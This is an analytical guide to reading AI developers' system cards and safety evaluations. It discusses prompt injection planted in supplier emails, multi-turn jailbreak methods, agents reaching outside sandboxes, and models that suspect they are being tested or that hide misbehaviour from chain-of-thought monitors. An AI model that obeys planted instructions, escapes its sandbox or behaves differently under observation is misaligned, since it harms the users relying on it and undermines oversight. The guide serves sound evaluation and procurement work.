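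No test has a pass mark for being "far from" able to replace research staff, so that claim depends on Anthropic's judgement. The outside testing it mentions is weaker than independent confirmation. According to METR's summary of the work (2026), METR had access to the model over 10 business days, used five tasks and called the evaluation preliminary. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR said that it did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It is therefore fair to describe the testing as "consistent with" the claim, but not as confirming it. A company buying a purchasing tool can record this claim without studying it further, while a ministry that worries about the pace of AI development might examine it closely.

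Anthropic reports, in the same sentence as the low refusal rate, that Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested. Both results may occur because the model is more likely to help with security work in general. How much this matters to the purchasing company depends on who can give the tool instructions. The risk is modest if only the company's own buyers can, but if suppliers can chat with the tool, the company needs the refusal rate with safeguards on before it approves anything.

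The summary lists other regressions. Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests than Opus 5 did, mainly when the requests were about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. The safety paragraph near the top of the launch page lists only gains and adds that the company's alignment testing "still has limits".

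### Wording that changes the meaning

Developers choose their words carefully in these documents, and a small phrase can decide how much a claim is worth.

Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" in Opus 5.5. How reassuring this is depends on the search. If hundreds of skilled people attacked the model for weeks and found nothing, it is reassuring, but if a few people tried for an afternoon, it means very little. Next to any "no evidence" claim, the lead should note who looked, for how long, and whether they would probably have found the problem if it existed. The same applies to Anthropic's statement that it sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities.

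In a passage that thezvi quotes, Google writes of its model Argon that it cannot rule out "the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds", including those for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. "Unmitigated" means without safeguards, and "approaching" means near the threshold. Google has not said that Argon crossed any of them. A developer may write "cannot rule out" because the model did alarmingly well, or because the tests were too easy to show where its abilities end. The developer's next steps are a better guide to how seriously it took the result, and Google says that it added protections. Two developers with identical results could write "no evidence that the model crosses the threshold" and "we cannot rule out that it does", so a change of phrase from one card to the next may reflect new results or only a more cautious writer.

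When a report calls a model "comparable to" another, the reader has to look up the other model. For example, Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological risks. Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier as a version of its most capable model, so the similarity is no sign that Opus 5.5 is weak. Small declines can also add up over several releases, even if each model is "comparable" to the one before.

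In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI similarly writes that the model performs "on par" with GPT-5.4 Thinking on tests of disallowed content and that, for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant. This means the drop in those categories could be due to chance, but there may be others where it probably isn't. On extremism, GPT-5.5 scored 0.925, while the three earlier models in the table scored 1.000. On hateful content it scored 0.868, which OpenAI attributes in a footnote to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. That is plausible, but if the test counts permitted answers as failures, the earlier models' scores may have the same flaw, and the comparison needs redoing for all of them.

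Google describes the red-teaming of Argon as having **"satisfied required launch thresholds."** This establishes that Google had a limit and judged the results to be within it. To use the statement, a customer would need to know what the limit was, whether Google set it before seeing the results, and how close Argon came to it.

Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on election integrity, but the difference was "within the margin of error." The drop could be due to chance, so the model may or may not have become worse. A small test has a wide margin of error, so it can miss a real decline.

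Anthropic qualifies its claims about both cyber tests and prompt injection with the words "that we report". The qualifier is honest, but it leaves open whether Anthropic ran other tests. After Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's for Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that both companies described tests as informative and then withheld the results, and that Google did so far more often. The lead should list any test that a developer names without giving a result.

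Some phrases matter only to certain customers. Anthropic says it has chosen a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" for Opus 5.5 while it works to reduce its filters' false positives. This means that, for now, the filters will block more legitimate requests than necessary. The purchasing company may never notice, but a firm that tests software for security flaws probably will.

### Comparisons that flatter

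thezvi complains that the baselines change in the Argon report, and a reader can check part of this against Google's summary, as he presents it. For prompt injection, Google writes that Argon "significantly outperforms Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests". For sexual abuse material and other forbidden content, Google compares Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro. For dangerous capabilities, it compares Argon with "previous Gemini models", which the sentence does not name.

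The baseline does change, but it is harder to show that Google changed it to flatter Argon, because that depends on the results Google left out. If Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted prompt injection better than 3.8 Flash, choosing Flash helped Argon. If Pro resisted it worse, the choice made no difference to the verdict. Google could argue that neither model is the obvious predecessor, since Flash is newer and Pro belongs to a larger class, but it could have reported results for both.

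In one test of Opus 5.5, Anthropic compares the model with two others. It reports that a version with reduced safety training was more capable at running a simulated influence campaign than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. A reader who saw only one of those comparisons would get a different impression of the danger. Elsewhere in the summary, Anthropic compares dangerous abilities mostly with Mythos 5.1 and everyday safety with Opus 5. This is sensible because Mythos 5.1 is the tougher comparison for dangerous abilities and Opus 5 is the model customers are likely to be replacing. The switch also doesn't hide bad news, because several of the comparisons with Opus 5 are unfavourable.

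To check a document for selective comparison, the lead can list the older models that appear in each results table, which takes about ten minutes. If a model is missing from a table, its own system card may contain the figure, provided the developer has not changed the test since. The most useful baseline is usually the model the organisation uses now, so a hospital that already runs Gemini 3.1 Pro has little use for a comparison with Flash.

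Percentage improvements need a starting point too. According to thezvi, Argon's hallucination rates are down by more than two-thirds. That could mean a fall from 30% to 9% or from 3% to 0.9%, and a hospital might accept a rate of 0.9% but not 9%. The claim sheet should record the rates before and after the improvement.

### What the documents tend to omit

Researchers have counted what is missing across many of these documents. *What's documented in AI*, the 2024 study of 32,111 model cards, established the method using cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) later examined 100 cards from the same site and the documents for five frontier models. More than 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, its computing requirements and the measures used to evaluate it. About 65% contained something on safety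 evaluation and about 60% mentioned uses to avoid, often superficially. The researchers also found 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information. A reader who searches a card for "intended use" and finds nothing should therefore try other words before recording a gap.

Mamirov and colleagues scored the public documentation of 50 models. For each item on a list, three language models voted on whether the information was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The paper's text describes 23 items, but its table of weights has 36. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic received about 80% of the available points for their documentation, while most providers received less than 60%. The 50 models together lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, 148 of a possible 200. They also lost 124 points on hallucinations and 116 on child safety.

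The May 2024 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures company disclosure, relied on information that developers supplied, according to Mamirov and colleagues. They counted only what anyone can find online, which puts them closer to a customer's position.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) lists what a reader needs to know about a test score, based on a review of 52 papers on good evaluation practice and interviews with people who use test results. The researchers applied part of the list to nearly 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt format or the maximum length of an answer. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside party supplied these settings 16.6%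 of the time and the developer never did. Part of this gap may exist because settings that developers gave in long PDFs did not reach the database.

Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A developer's score may be accurate, but usually nobody else has published one to compare it with. A score's label can also mislead. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to the advanced problems in MATH-500, one of a family of benchmarks. The claim sheet should therefore give the full name of the test, the part used and the scoring rule. There are also narrower reporting standards, such as STREAM for tests of dangerous capabilities.

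Completeness scores don't measure quality. The first version of the Opus 4.5 card made a specific but incorrect statement about training on ARC-AGI-1, which a scoring scheme like that of Mamirov and colleagues would presumably have credited as detailed. Their weights are also a matter of opinion. A description of the model's architecture earns four points and red-teaming results earn one, but most governance leads would want the reverse. A high score means that a developer has addressed many subjects, not that the tests were hard enough or resemble the customer's use. For a hospital, one well-run test on discharge letters would be more useful than a hundred pages on other things. The scores are most useful for identifying subjects that a whole industry tends to leave out, such as deception, so that customers can ask every vendor about them.

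Developers omit some details deliberately, for reasonable security reasons. A full set of test questions and model answers on growing a pathogen would partly be instructions for growing it. If a developer published the exact prompts that got past its filters, others could reuse them before it fixed the weakness. A precise account of what triggers a filter would help people word their requests to avoid it. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, after which the test no longer measures much.

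This case is much weaker for the number of attempts, the tester's identity or the choice of baseline, which are of little use to an attacker. It is harder to judge for failure rates, because a breakdown by subject shows where protections are weakest. Yet developers often publish such findings, as Anthropic did when it disclosed that Opus 5.5 had become worse on surveillance and influence operations. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information. thezvi thinks Google kept its description of Argon's safeguards vague to protect trade secrets, which a customer has less reason to accept than a real security risk.

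The lead can mark each gap in the last column of the claim sheet as a security matter, a commercial secret or unexplained, and start with the unexplained ones. For the purchasing tool, the first question to send Anthropic is how often Opus 5.5 refuses malicious requests with the production safeguards on. A single percentage could answer that without revealing how the safeguards work.

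## How a safety test produces its number

Even a single percentage, such as the refusal rate that the purchasing company wants from Anthropic, depends on many choices by whoever built the test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests that somebody built. To judge what a score is worth, a reader has to find out how the tester made those choices.

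The Astra card contains two very different results for indirect prompt injection, such as instructions planted in a supplier's email. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted the attack in 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, estimated that attackers with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be true because OpenAI counted single queries, while Gray Swan counted scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts worked, and the two used different attacks. The table breaks down both tests.

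| Part of the test | Question to ask | OpenAI's internal test | Gray Swan's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Where did they come from, and how hard are they? | Attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | 1,810 curated attacks from Gray Swan's IPI Arena, covering coding, tool use and computer use |
| Model version | Is it the version on sale? | Not stated beyond the model's name | A saved version of Astra |
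| Safeguards | On or off? | Not stated | On |
| Elicitation and harness | Which tools, instructions and reasoning effort did the model have? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Attempts | How many tries did the model or the attacker get? | One result per query | 1, 10 or 15 per scenario |
| Grader | Who or what decided that an attack had worked? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Scoring rule | What does the percentage count? | Queries in which the model resisted (higher is better) | Estimated chance of at least one successful attack, averaged across types of harmful behaviour (lower is better) |
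| Comparison | Better than what? | 96.23%, apparently for GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

"Not stated" means that the card's section on prompt injection doesn't give the information. OpenAI introduced the internal test in its GPT-5.6 card, so the lead should look for the missing entries there before asking the company.

### The tasks

Developers rarely draw test tasks at random from ordinary use. OpenAI built the main content-safety test in the Astra card around conversations that its existing models had not yet handled well. Its factuality test uses ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for errors. OpenAI warns that error rates on these sets don't represent normal traffic, so a hospital can't treat Astra's error rate on flagged conversations as the share of discharge letters that will contain a mistake.

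Hard cases are still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being graded. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test understated how often they do so. But models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. OpenAI was studying its own models, but the result supports using such tests to rank models rather than to predict how often they will fail.

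Many safety tests send the model a single message and grade the reply. Anthropic argues in its November paper that this misses harm that develops over a conversation. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's reason: "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes an example from the paper in which a user asks for help with a romance scam but presents it as finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal that the user is looking for vulnerable people to exploit. Anthropic therefore has a second AI model play the user and react to each answer, and the tested model fails if any of its answers is inappropriate.

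The difference can be large for agents. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* describes STING, an automated attacker built by researchers at the Swiss university EPFL. STING splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests and adapts them during the conversation. Across 176 scenarios, this approach consistently worked better than a single prompt, and some models completed about twice as many harmful tasks. A good score on a single-prompt test is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who works over several turns.

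A test is contaminated when the model's training data included its questions or answers, because the model can then score well through memorization. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, on which Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. It built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, and the scores fell to 39.0% and 5.5%. Some of the fall may have come from harder tasks, so it isn't a clean measure of memorization. Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is in a test of dangerous abilities like this one, and safer than it is in a test of good behaviour.

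A test is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. OpenAI retired two older prompt-injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", for this reason. It says that Astra has now also saturated its test of users trying to override higher-priority instructions, with a score of 99.99%. Such a score shows that Astra withstands the attacks in that set, but a new kind of attack may still work. When a developer retires a test, readers can no longer follow the same measure from one card to the next.

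Some tests are faulty. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, with automated checks that decide whether a solution works. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the SWE-bench family among the common tests of a model's ability to act autonomously. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

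Flawed checks lower the score, while remembered answers raise it, and a model may pass a flawed check because it remembers the answer the check expects. Correcting a published score for both faults requires going back to the individual problems. OpenAI also audited the related SWE-bench Pro in 2026, so a reader who finds either benchmark in a card should look up the audit before relying on the score. Neither benchmark appears in the coding table on Astra's launch page.

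### The model version and its safeguards

During training, developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the one they test may differ from the one they sell. A model can also differ between products under the same name. OpenAI notes on Astra's launch page that GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat differs slightly from the API version, which OpenAI used for comparison.

A score sometimes combines answers from more than one model. When OpenAI tested Claude Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, it let Claude Opus 5 answer the questions that Anthropic's service refused. Fable's score of 58.1 therefore includes some of Opus's answers, which a customer without this fallback would not get.

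OpenAI ran the Astra card's tests of jailbreaks and restriction-following without production safeguards. Safeguards usually lower the failure rate, but they may help one model much more than another. On OpenAI's internal test of safe computer use, Sol had a failure rate of 22.0% and Astra 2.4%. With Auto-review, the second model that checks commands in Codex, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%. Sol failed about nine times as often as Astra without Auto-review, but only a little over twice as often with it. The comparison without Auto-review therefore overstates how much a customer who uses it would gain by upgrading from Sol to Astra.

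For dangerous abilities, results without safeguards show what someone could do after getting past the safeguards. Results with safeguards also depend on how well the safeguards held during the test, so a reader needs both.

### Elicitation and the harness

The harness is the software that runs the model and gives it tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's engineers point out that testing an agent always tests the model and its harness together.

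Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, show how much the harness can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published them on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. Context is the material a model can draw on at one time. During a long task, it outgrows the space available, so the software has to select what to keep.

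OpenAI put the 99.9% in its launch table, beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for Sol. It explains in a footnote that its harness changes two settings to better match real-world performance, and that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. This is a reasonable defence, since customers who use the same OpenAI interface get those settings too. But the figure to use when comparing Astra with other companies' models is 62.7%, which ARC Prize treats as like-for-like and which still gives Astra a wide lead.

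Instructions are also part of the harness, and they can change a safety result about as much as a new model does. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% without instructions on when to stop and ask the user, and 7.4% with them. Astra's rate without them was 6.8%. OpenAI gives these instructions to its own users by default, but a vendor that writes its own instructions may leave these out, so the purchasing company should ask to see the part of the vendor's instructions that covers payments.

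Anthropic found a similar effect when it gave Claude models routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment). According to the company's announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent models looked or reached outside the sandbox 21–32% of the time. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. A test with vague instructions measures how a model behaves when nobody has told it the rules, which happens often in real offices, but it is weak evidence of how a carefully configured product will behave.

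Reasoning settings can matter just as much. Cisco ran multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and on, using the same harness and prompts. The attack success rate was 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. Cisco sells security products and gains from alarming results, but that interest doesn't explain a difference between two settings of one model. OpenAI's launch table lists each model's best score at any reasoning effort, so a vendor that chooses a cheap, fast setting may get lower scores.

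Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance. Too little of it makes a model look less capable, and hence less dangerous, than it is. A model may also score badly because it refused to answer or underperformed on purpose. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to rule out both before they treat a low score as evidence of a lack of ability. The lead can look for how often the model refused during the test and whether the developer also tested a version trained not to refuse.

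### The number of attempts

Someone whose attack fails can usually try again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* attempts fail. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, so *p* is 0.21%, or 0.0021. With 15 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9979<sup>15</sup>, or about 3.1%. With 300 attempts, which a dishonest supplier could easily send by email, it is about 47%.

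Repetition therefore explains only part of the gap between 0.21% and Gray Swan's 8.5%. The choice of attacks may explain much of the rest. OpenAI tested Astra with GPT-Red, which it had also used to train Astra to resist attacks, and Astra may resist the kinds of attack it was trained on better than new ones. OpenAI took half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training, but it describes no such precaution for the prompt-injection test.

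If the earlier 96.23% belongs to Sol, then Sol failed 3.77% of the time, and the formula predicts that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in about 44% of cases. Gray Swan's estimate for Sol was much lower, at 27.0%. By this calculation, Gray Swan's attacks were harder than OpenAI's for Astra but easier for Sol. We would expect this if training against GPT-Red helped Astra most with GPT-Red's own attacks, although differences in safeguards or harness could also have contributed.

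The prediction also assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, allow a rough check. Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt. If its attempts were independent, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts, but it solved only 68.7%. This is probably because the tasks differ in difficulty, so that Sol solves some almost every time and cannot solve others however often it tries.

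Attacks may behave the same way, succeeding on the first attempt in some scenarios and failing all 15 times in others. The formula would then overstate how much repeated attempts help an attacker. But a real attacker learns from each failure and changes the next message, so repeated attempts may help more than the formula predicts.

OpenAI's chart of the Gray Swan results gives estimates for 1, 10 and 15 attempts, which can help a customer choose safeguards. If the rate barely rises after the first attempt, the weakness lies in a few scenarios, and the customer can try to keep the agent out of them. If the rate rises steadily, limiting repeated messages from the same sender should help more.

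Giving a model fewer attempts in a test of dangerous abilities makes it look safer, as does giving an attacker fewer attempts. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes a test of AI research skills on which Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to give the model several attempts. People who misuse a model can run it several times and keep the best result, so a score based on a single attempt understates the danger.

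### The grader

Someone or something has to decide whether each answer or action counts as a failure. A program can check some outcomes directly, such as whether a payment went through. Developers increasingly use other AI models, often called judges, to grade written answers, because there are too many for people to read.

The crudest automatic graders look for particular words. One of the graders in *Style Over Substance* (2026) marks a reply as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and as unsafe otherwise. It would pass a reply that began "I'm sorry to hear that" and went on to explain how to make a poison. AI judges can consider the content, but they also make mistakes. The same paper reports that adding text around a reply can reverse the judge's verdict even when the content stays the same.

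Anthropic lists further weaknesses of AI judges in its November paper. As Kumari reports, a judge may overlook harmful information, for instance because the reply also contains a warning. It may also favour longer answers, or prefer models from its own developer. The last weakness matters for OpenAI's launch table, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded the Claude models' answers on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI discloses this, and detailed scoring criteria leave a judge less room for preference. Still, a hospital choosing between Claude and Astra could reasonably ask whether a grader from another company would rank the models in the same order.

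A developer can check a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. *ALTSTEER* (2026) did this on 100 harmful prompts with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as the judge. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human raters 99.0% of the time on whether a reply was a refusal, but 91.3% of the time on whether it offered a constructive alternative. Because a judge may be less reliable on some questions than others, the agreement rate should be measured on the same test that the card reports.

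Even 99% agreement may be too low when failures are rare. In 10,000 queries, a true failure rate of 0.21% means 21 failures. A judge that is wrong 1% of the time would make about 100 mistakes, mostly by marking properly handled queries as failures. The measured rate would then mainly reflect the judge's errors. This may not affect OpenAI's 99.79%, since a program may have checked what the agent did, but the lead needs to know who or what the grader was before relying much on the last decimal places.

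Adding a second AI judge may not solve the problem. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of training models to refuse harmful requests, found that safety judges share a blind spot, so they can all agree and still be wrong. It recommends audits that do not rely on the judges. For an important result, the lead can ask whether people read a random sample of the answers, including ones that passed.

### The scoring rule

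The scoring rule turns the grader's verdicts into the published number. On HealthBench Professional, answers earn points for each criterion they meet. Longer answers can meet more criteria, so OpenAI deducts points for length. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, 1,185 above the 2,000 that receive no adjustment. At 1.47 points per 500 characters, the deduction is about 3.5 points (1,185 ÷ 500 × 1.47). This lowers the raw score of 68.2, which OpenAI corrected after launch, to 64.7.

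On the original HealthBench, a more general test, the adjustment changes how the models rank. The deduction there is 2.99 points, and answers shorter than 2,000 characters get a bonus at the same rate.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,259–2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

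The range for GPT-5.5 covers variants of the test. On HealthBench itself, its answers averaged 2,313 characters. The adjustment moves Astra from last to first among these three models. OpenAI has a good reason to deduct points for length, since padding can raise a score without making an answer more useful to a clinician. But the size of the deduction is a judgment call, and a hospital that values thorough answers might prefer the raw scores, which OpenAI also publishes.

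Refusal rates raise a question of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score very well on a refusal test. But Anthropic writes, in a paper Ryan quotes, "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." Anthropic makes a similar point about biology and cybersecurity, where it wants models to help with legitimate requests and withhold the operational details that could enable harm.

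A low refusal rate can also mislead. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) points out that a model may attempt a harmful request but give an incomplete or unsuccessful answer, which the graders may not count as harmful. Readers therefore need both the refusal rate and a measure of how harmful the other answers were.

It also needs a measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests. On *RefusalBench*, a public leaderboard of biology prompts, nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless ones ranged from 3% to 91%. The purchasing company should therefore ask Anthropic how often Opus 5.5 refuses harmless requests.

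A score also depends on whether the test counts messages or conversations. OpenAI scores its simulated mental-health conversations by the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies, while Anthropic fails a whole conversation for one bad answer. Suppose 1% of messages break the rules, independently of one another. OpenAI's method would give a score of 99%, but about 18% of conversations with 20 model messages would contain at least one violation. For a service that talks to vulnerable people, the share of conversations with a violation is probably more useful.

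### The comparison

A test can favour a new model because of how the developer chose the tasks. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attacker models instructed to get past earlier GPT models. Sol and GPT-5.5 do worse than Astra on this set, which OpenAI says is expected. Astra would probably look better even if it had as many weaknesses as Sol, but in different places, because nobody selected the prompts for their success against Astra. The same problem affects tests built from conversations that older models handled badly. A fairer comparison would give attackers equal time with each model.

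Gray Swan's attacks came from rounds held in the first half of 2026, months before Astra's release. Attackers who can practise on Astra itself may do better than 8.5%.

The settings should match as well. In OpenAI's launch table, the row for the BenchCAD benchmark lists 95.9% for Astra and 84.3% for Claude Fable 5.1. According to a footnote, the Claude scores reflect three modifications to the test, so the two scores may not measure quite the same thing.

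Comparisons between documents are riskier still. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores in earlier system cards with those in the Astra card. The safest comparison is between models that the same tester ran on the same tasks with the same settings. Even then, a small difference may fall within the confidence interval, the margin that allows for chance. If the purchasing company finds no such test of Astra and Opus 5.5, it can plant instructions in some supplier emails, run both models on the same emails, and count how often each model follows the planted instructions.

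## Checking the arithmetic

A company might plant instructions in supplier emails, run two models on them, and count 3 failures for one model and 7 for the other. It then has to decide whether the gap reflects a real difference between the models or chance. System cards raise the same problem with larger numbers, and a governance lead can work through most of it on a calculator with square-root and exponential keys.

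### Comparing two small counts

To predict how Astra would behave as a coding agent inside the company, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new last turn. Another AI model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. An automated monitor then rated each new turn for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system.

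Astra drew 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol drew 73 (0.135%). Counts of rare events vary by chance by roughly their own square root, which is about 6 for Astra and 9 for Sol. Another batch of similar tasks could easily have produced 28 flags for Astra, or 40. To see what this does to the comparison:

1. Divide one count by the other: 34 ÷ 73 = 0.47. This is OpenAI's "53% fewer".
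2. Add the reciprocals of the counts and take the square root: √(1/34 + 1/73) = 0.208. This is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, measured on the logarithm of the ratio.
3. Multiply by 1.96, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, and take the exponential: e<sup>0.407</sup> = 1.50.
4. Divide the ratio by this number and multiply it by the same number: 0.47 ÷ 1.50 = 0.31, and 0.47 × 1.50 = 0.70.

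The range from 0.31 to 0.70 is an approximate 95% confidence interval. If OpenAI repeated the study many times on fresh tasks, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio. Astra's rate of serious flags is therefore probably between 30% and 69% lower than Sol's. The interval excludes 1, which would mean no difference between the models, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The shortcut works for rare events. If the two models had different numbers of tasks, the first step is to divide the rates instead of the counts.

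Both models faced the same tasks, so Sol's were no harder. Using the same tasks also affects the interval, because the shortcut treats the two sets of results as unrelated. If 10 tasks had drawn flags for both models, for example, the proper interval would be slightly narrower, at 0.32 to 0.67. But many tasks may come from the same projects and resemble one another, which would widen the interval. The lead can ask OpenAI how many tasks drew flags for both models and how many projects the tasks came from.

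A confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for errors by the monitor. The monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, where Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information. If the monitor misses the same share of cases for both models, the ratio is still right. The difference would disappear only if the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's, for instance in 37% of cases against 80%. A gap that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one would still make Astra look better relative to Sol than it should.

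The simulated tools could also affect the result. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of real and simulated Astra episodes, and Sol mistook the simulated episode for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol, and a model that suspects a test may behave better. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain the result, though suspicion that didn't appear in the models' reasoning might.

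All the tasks came from inside OpenAI, which says the results are most useful for judging the risk of its own internal use. The results give a software firm fair reason to expect fewer serious oversteps from Astra than from Sol, but they are much less useful to the purchasing company because few of OpenAI's coding tasks are likely to have involved paying a supplier.

### Differences that could be luck

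If OpenAI had used only 5,000 tasks and found the same rates, Astra would have drawn about 3 flags and Sol about 7, the same counts as in the email test. The ratio would be 0.43, with an interval from 0.11 to 1.66. Because the interval includes 1, OpenAI would have to call the difference "not statistically significant", even though the models would be the same as in the larger study.

"Not statistically significant" therefore doesn't mean "no difference". In this example, the data are consistent with anything from a ninth of Sol's failures to two-thirds more. To show that two models are about equally safe, a developer needs a narrow interval around 1. This matters for the Astra card's tests that combine images and text, where Astra did worse than Sol on hateful content and OpenAI describes the regression as not statistically significant. A company that moderates images should ask for the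 unfavourable end of the interval and decide whether it could accept a decline of that size.

In a long table, some differences will look significant by luck. OpenAI's results from simulated workplaces compare Astra and Sol on seven kinds of misbehaviour, each with and without instructions on when to ask the user, which makes 14 comparisons. If the models were identical and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>, or 51%.

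In this table, Astra had the lower rate in 13 of the 14 comparisons and tied in the other, which is far too one-sided to be luck. Single rows are less reliable. When OpenAI gave Astra the instructions, its rate of data exfiltration (sending data where it should not go) rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, and its rate of service disruption rose from 0.0% to 0.3%. Two other rates fell and three didn't change, so these small rises are weak evidence that the instructions make Astra leak more data or disrupt more services.

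A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 14 comparisons, this means using 2.91 instead of 1.96 in the calculation above. This is strict and will hide some real differences, so the lead may prefer to choose the two or three rows that matter for the intended use before looking at the results. For a tool that holds supplier passwords, one of those rows would be searching for credentials. In the Codex simulation, OpenAI tracked 11 categories of misbehaviour, and Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol, even though it had fewer flags overall. The purchasing company should ask for the two counts behind that finding and put them through the same four steps.

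### When a test finds no failures

Neither model drew a severity-4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. But a model that behaved this way once in 100,000 tasks would more likely than not complete 54,218 tasks without doing so. The square-root method doesn't work for a count of zero, because the square root of zero is also zero.

Let *p* be the chance of failure in one run and *n* the number of independent runs. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance at 5%:

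(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of a clean result would be less than 5%.

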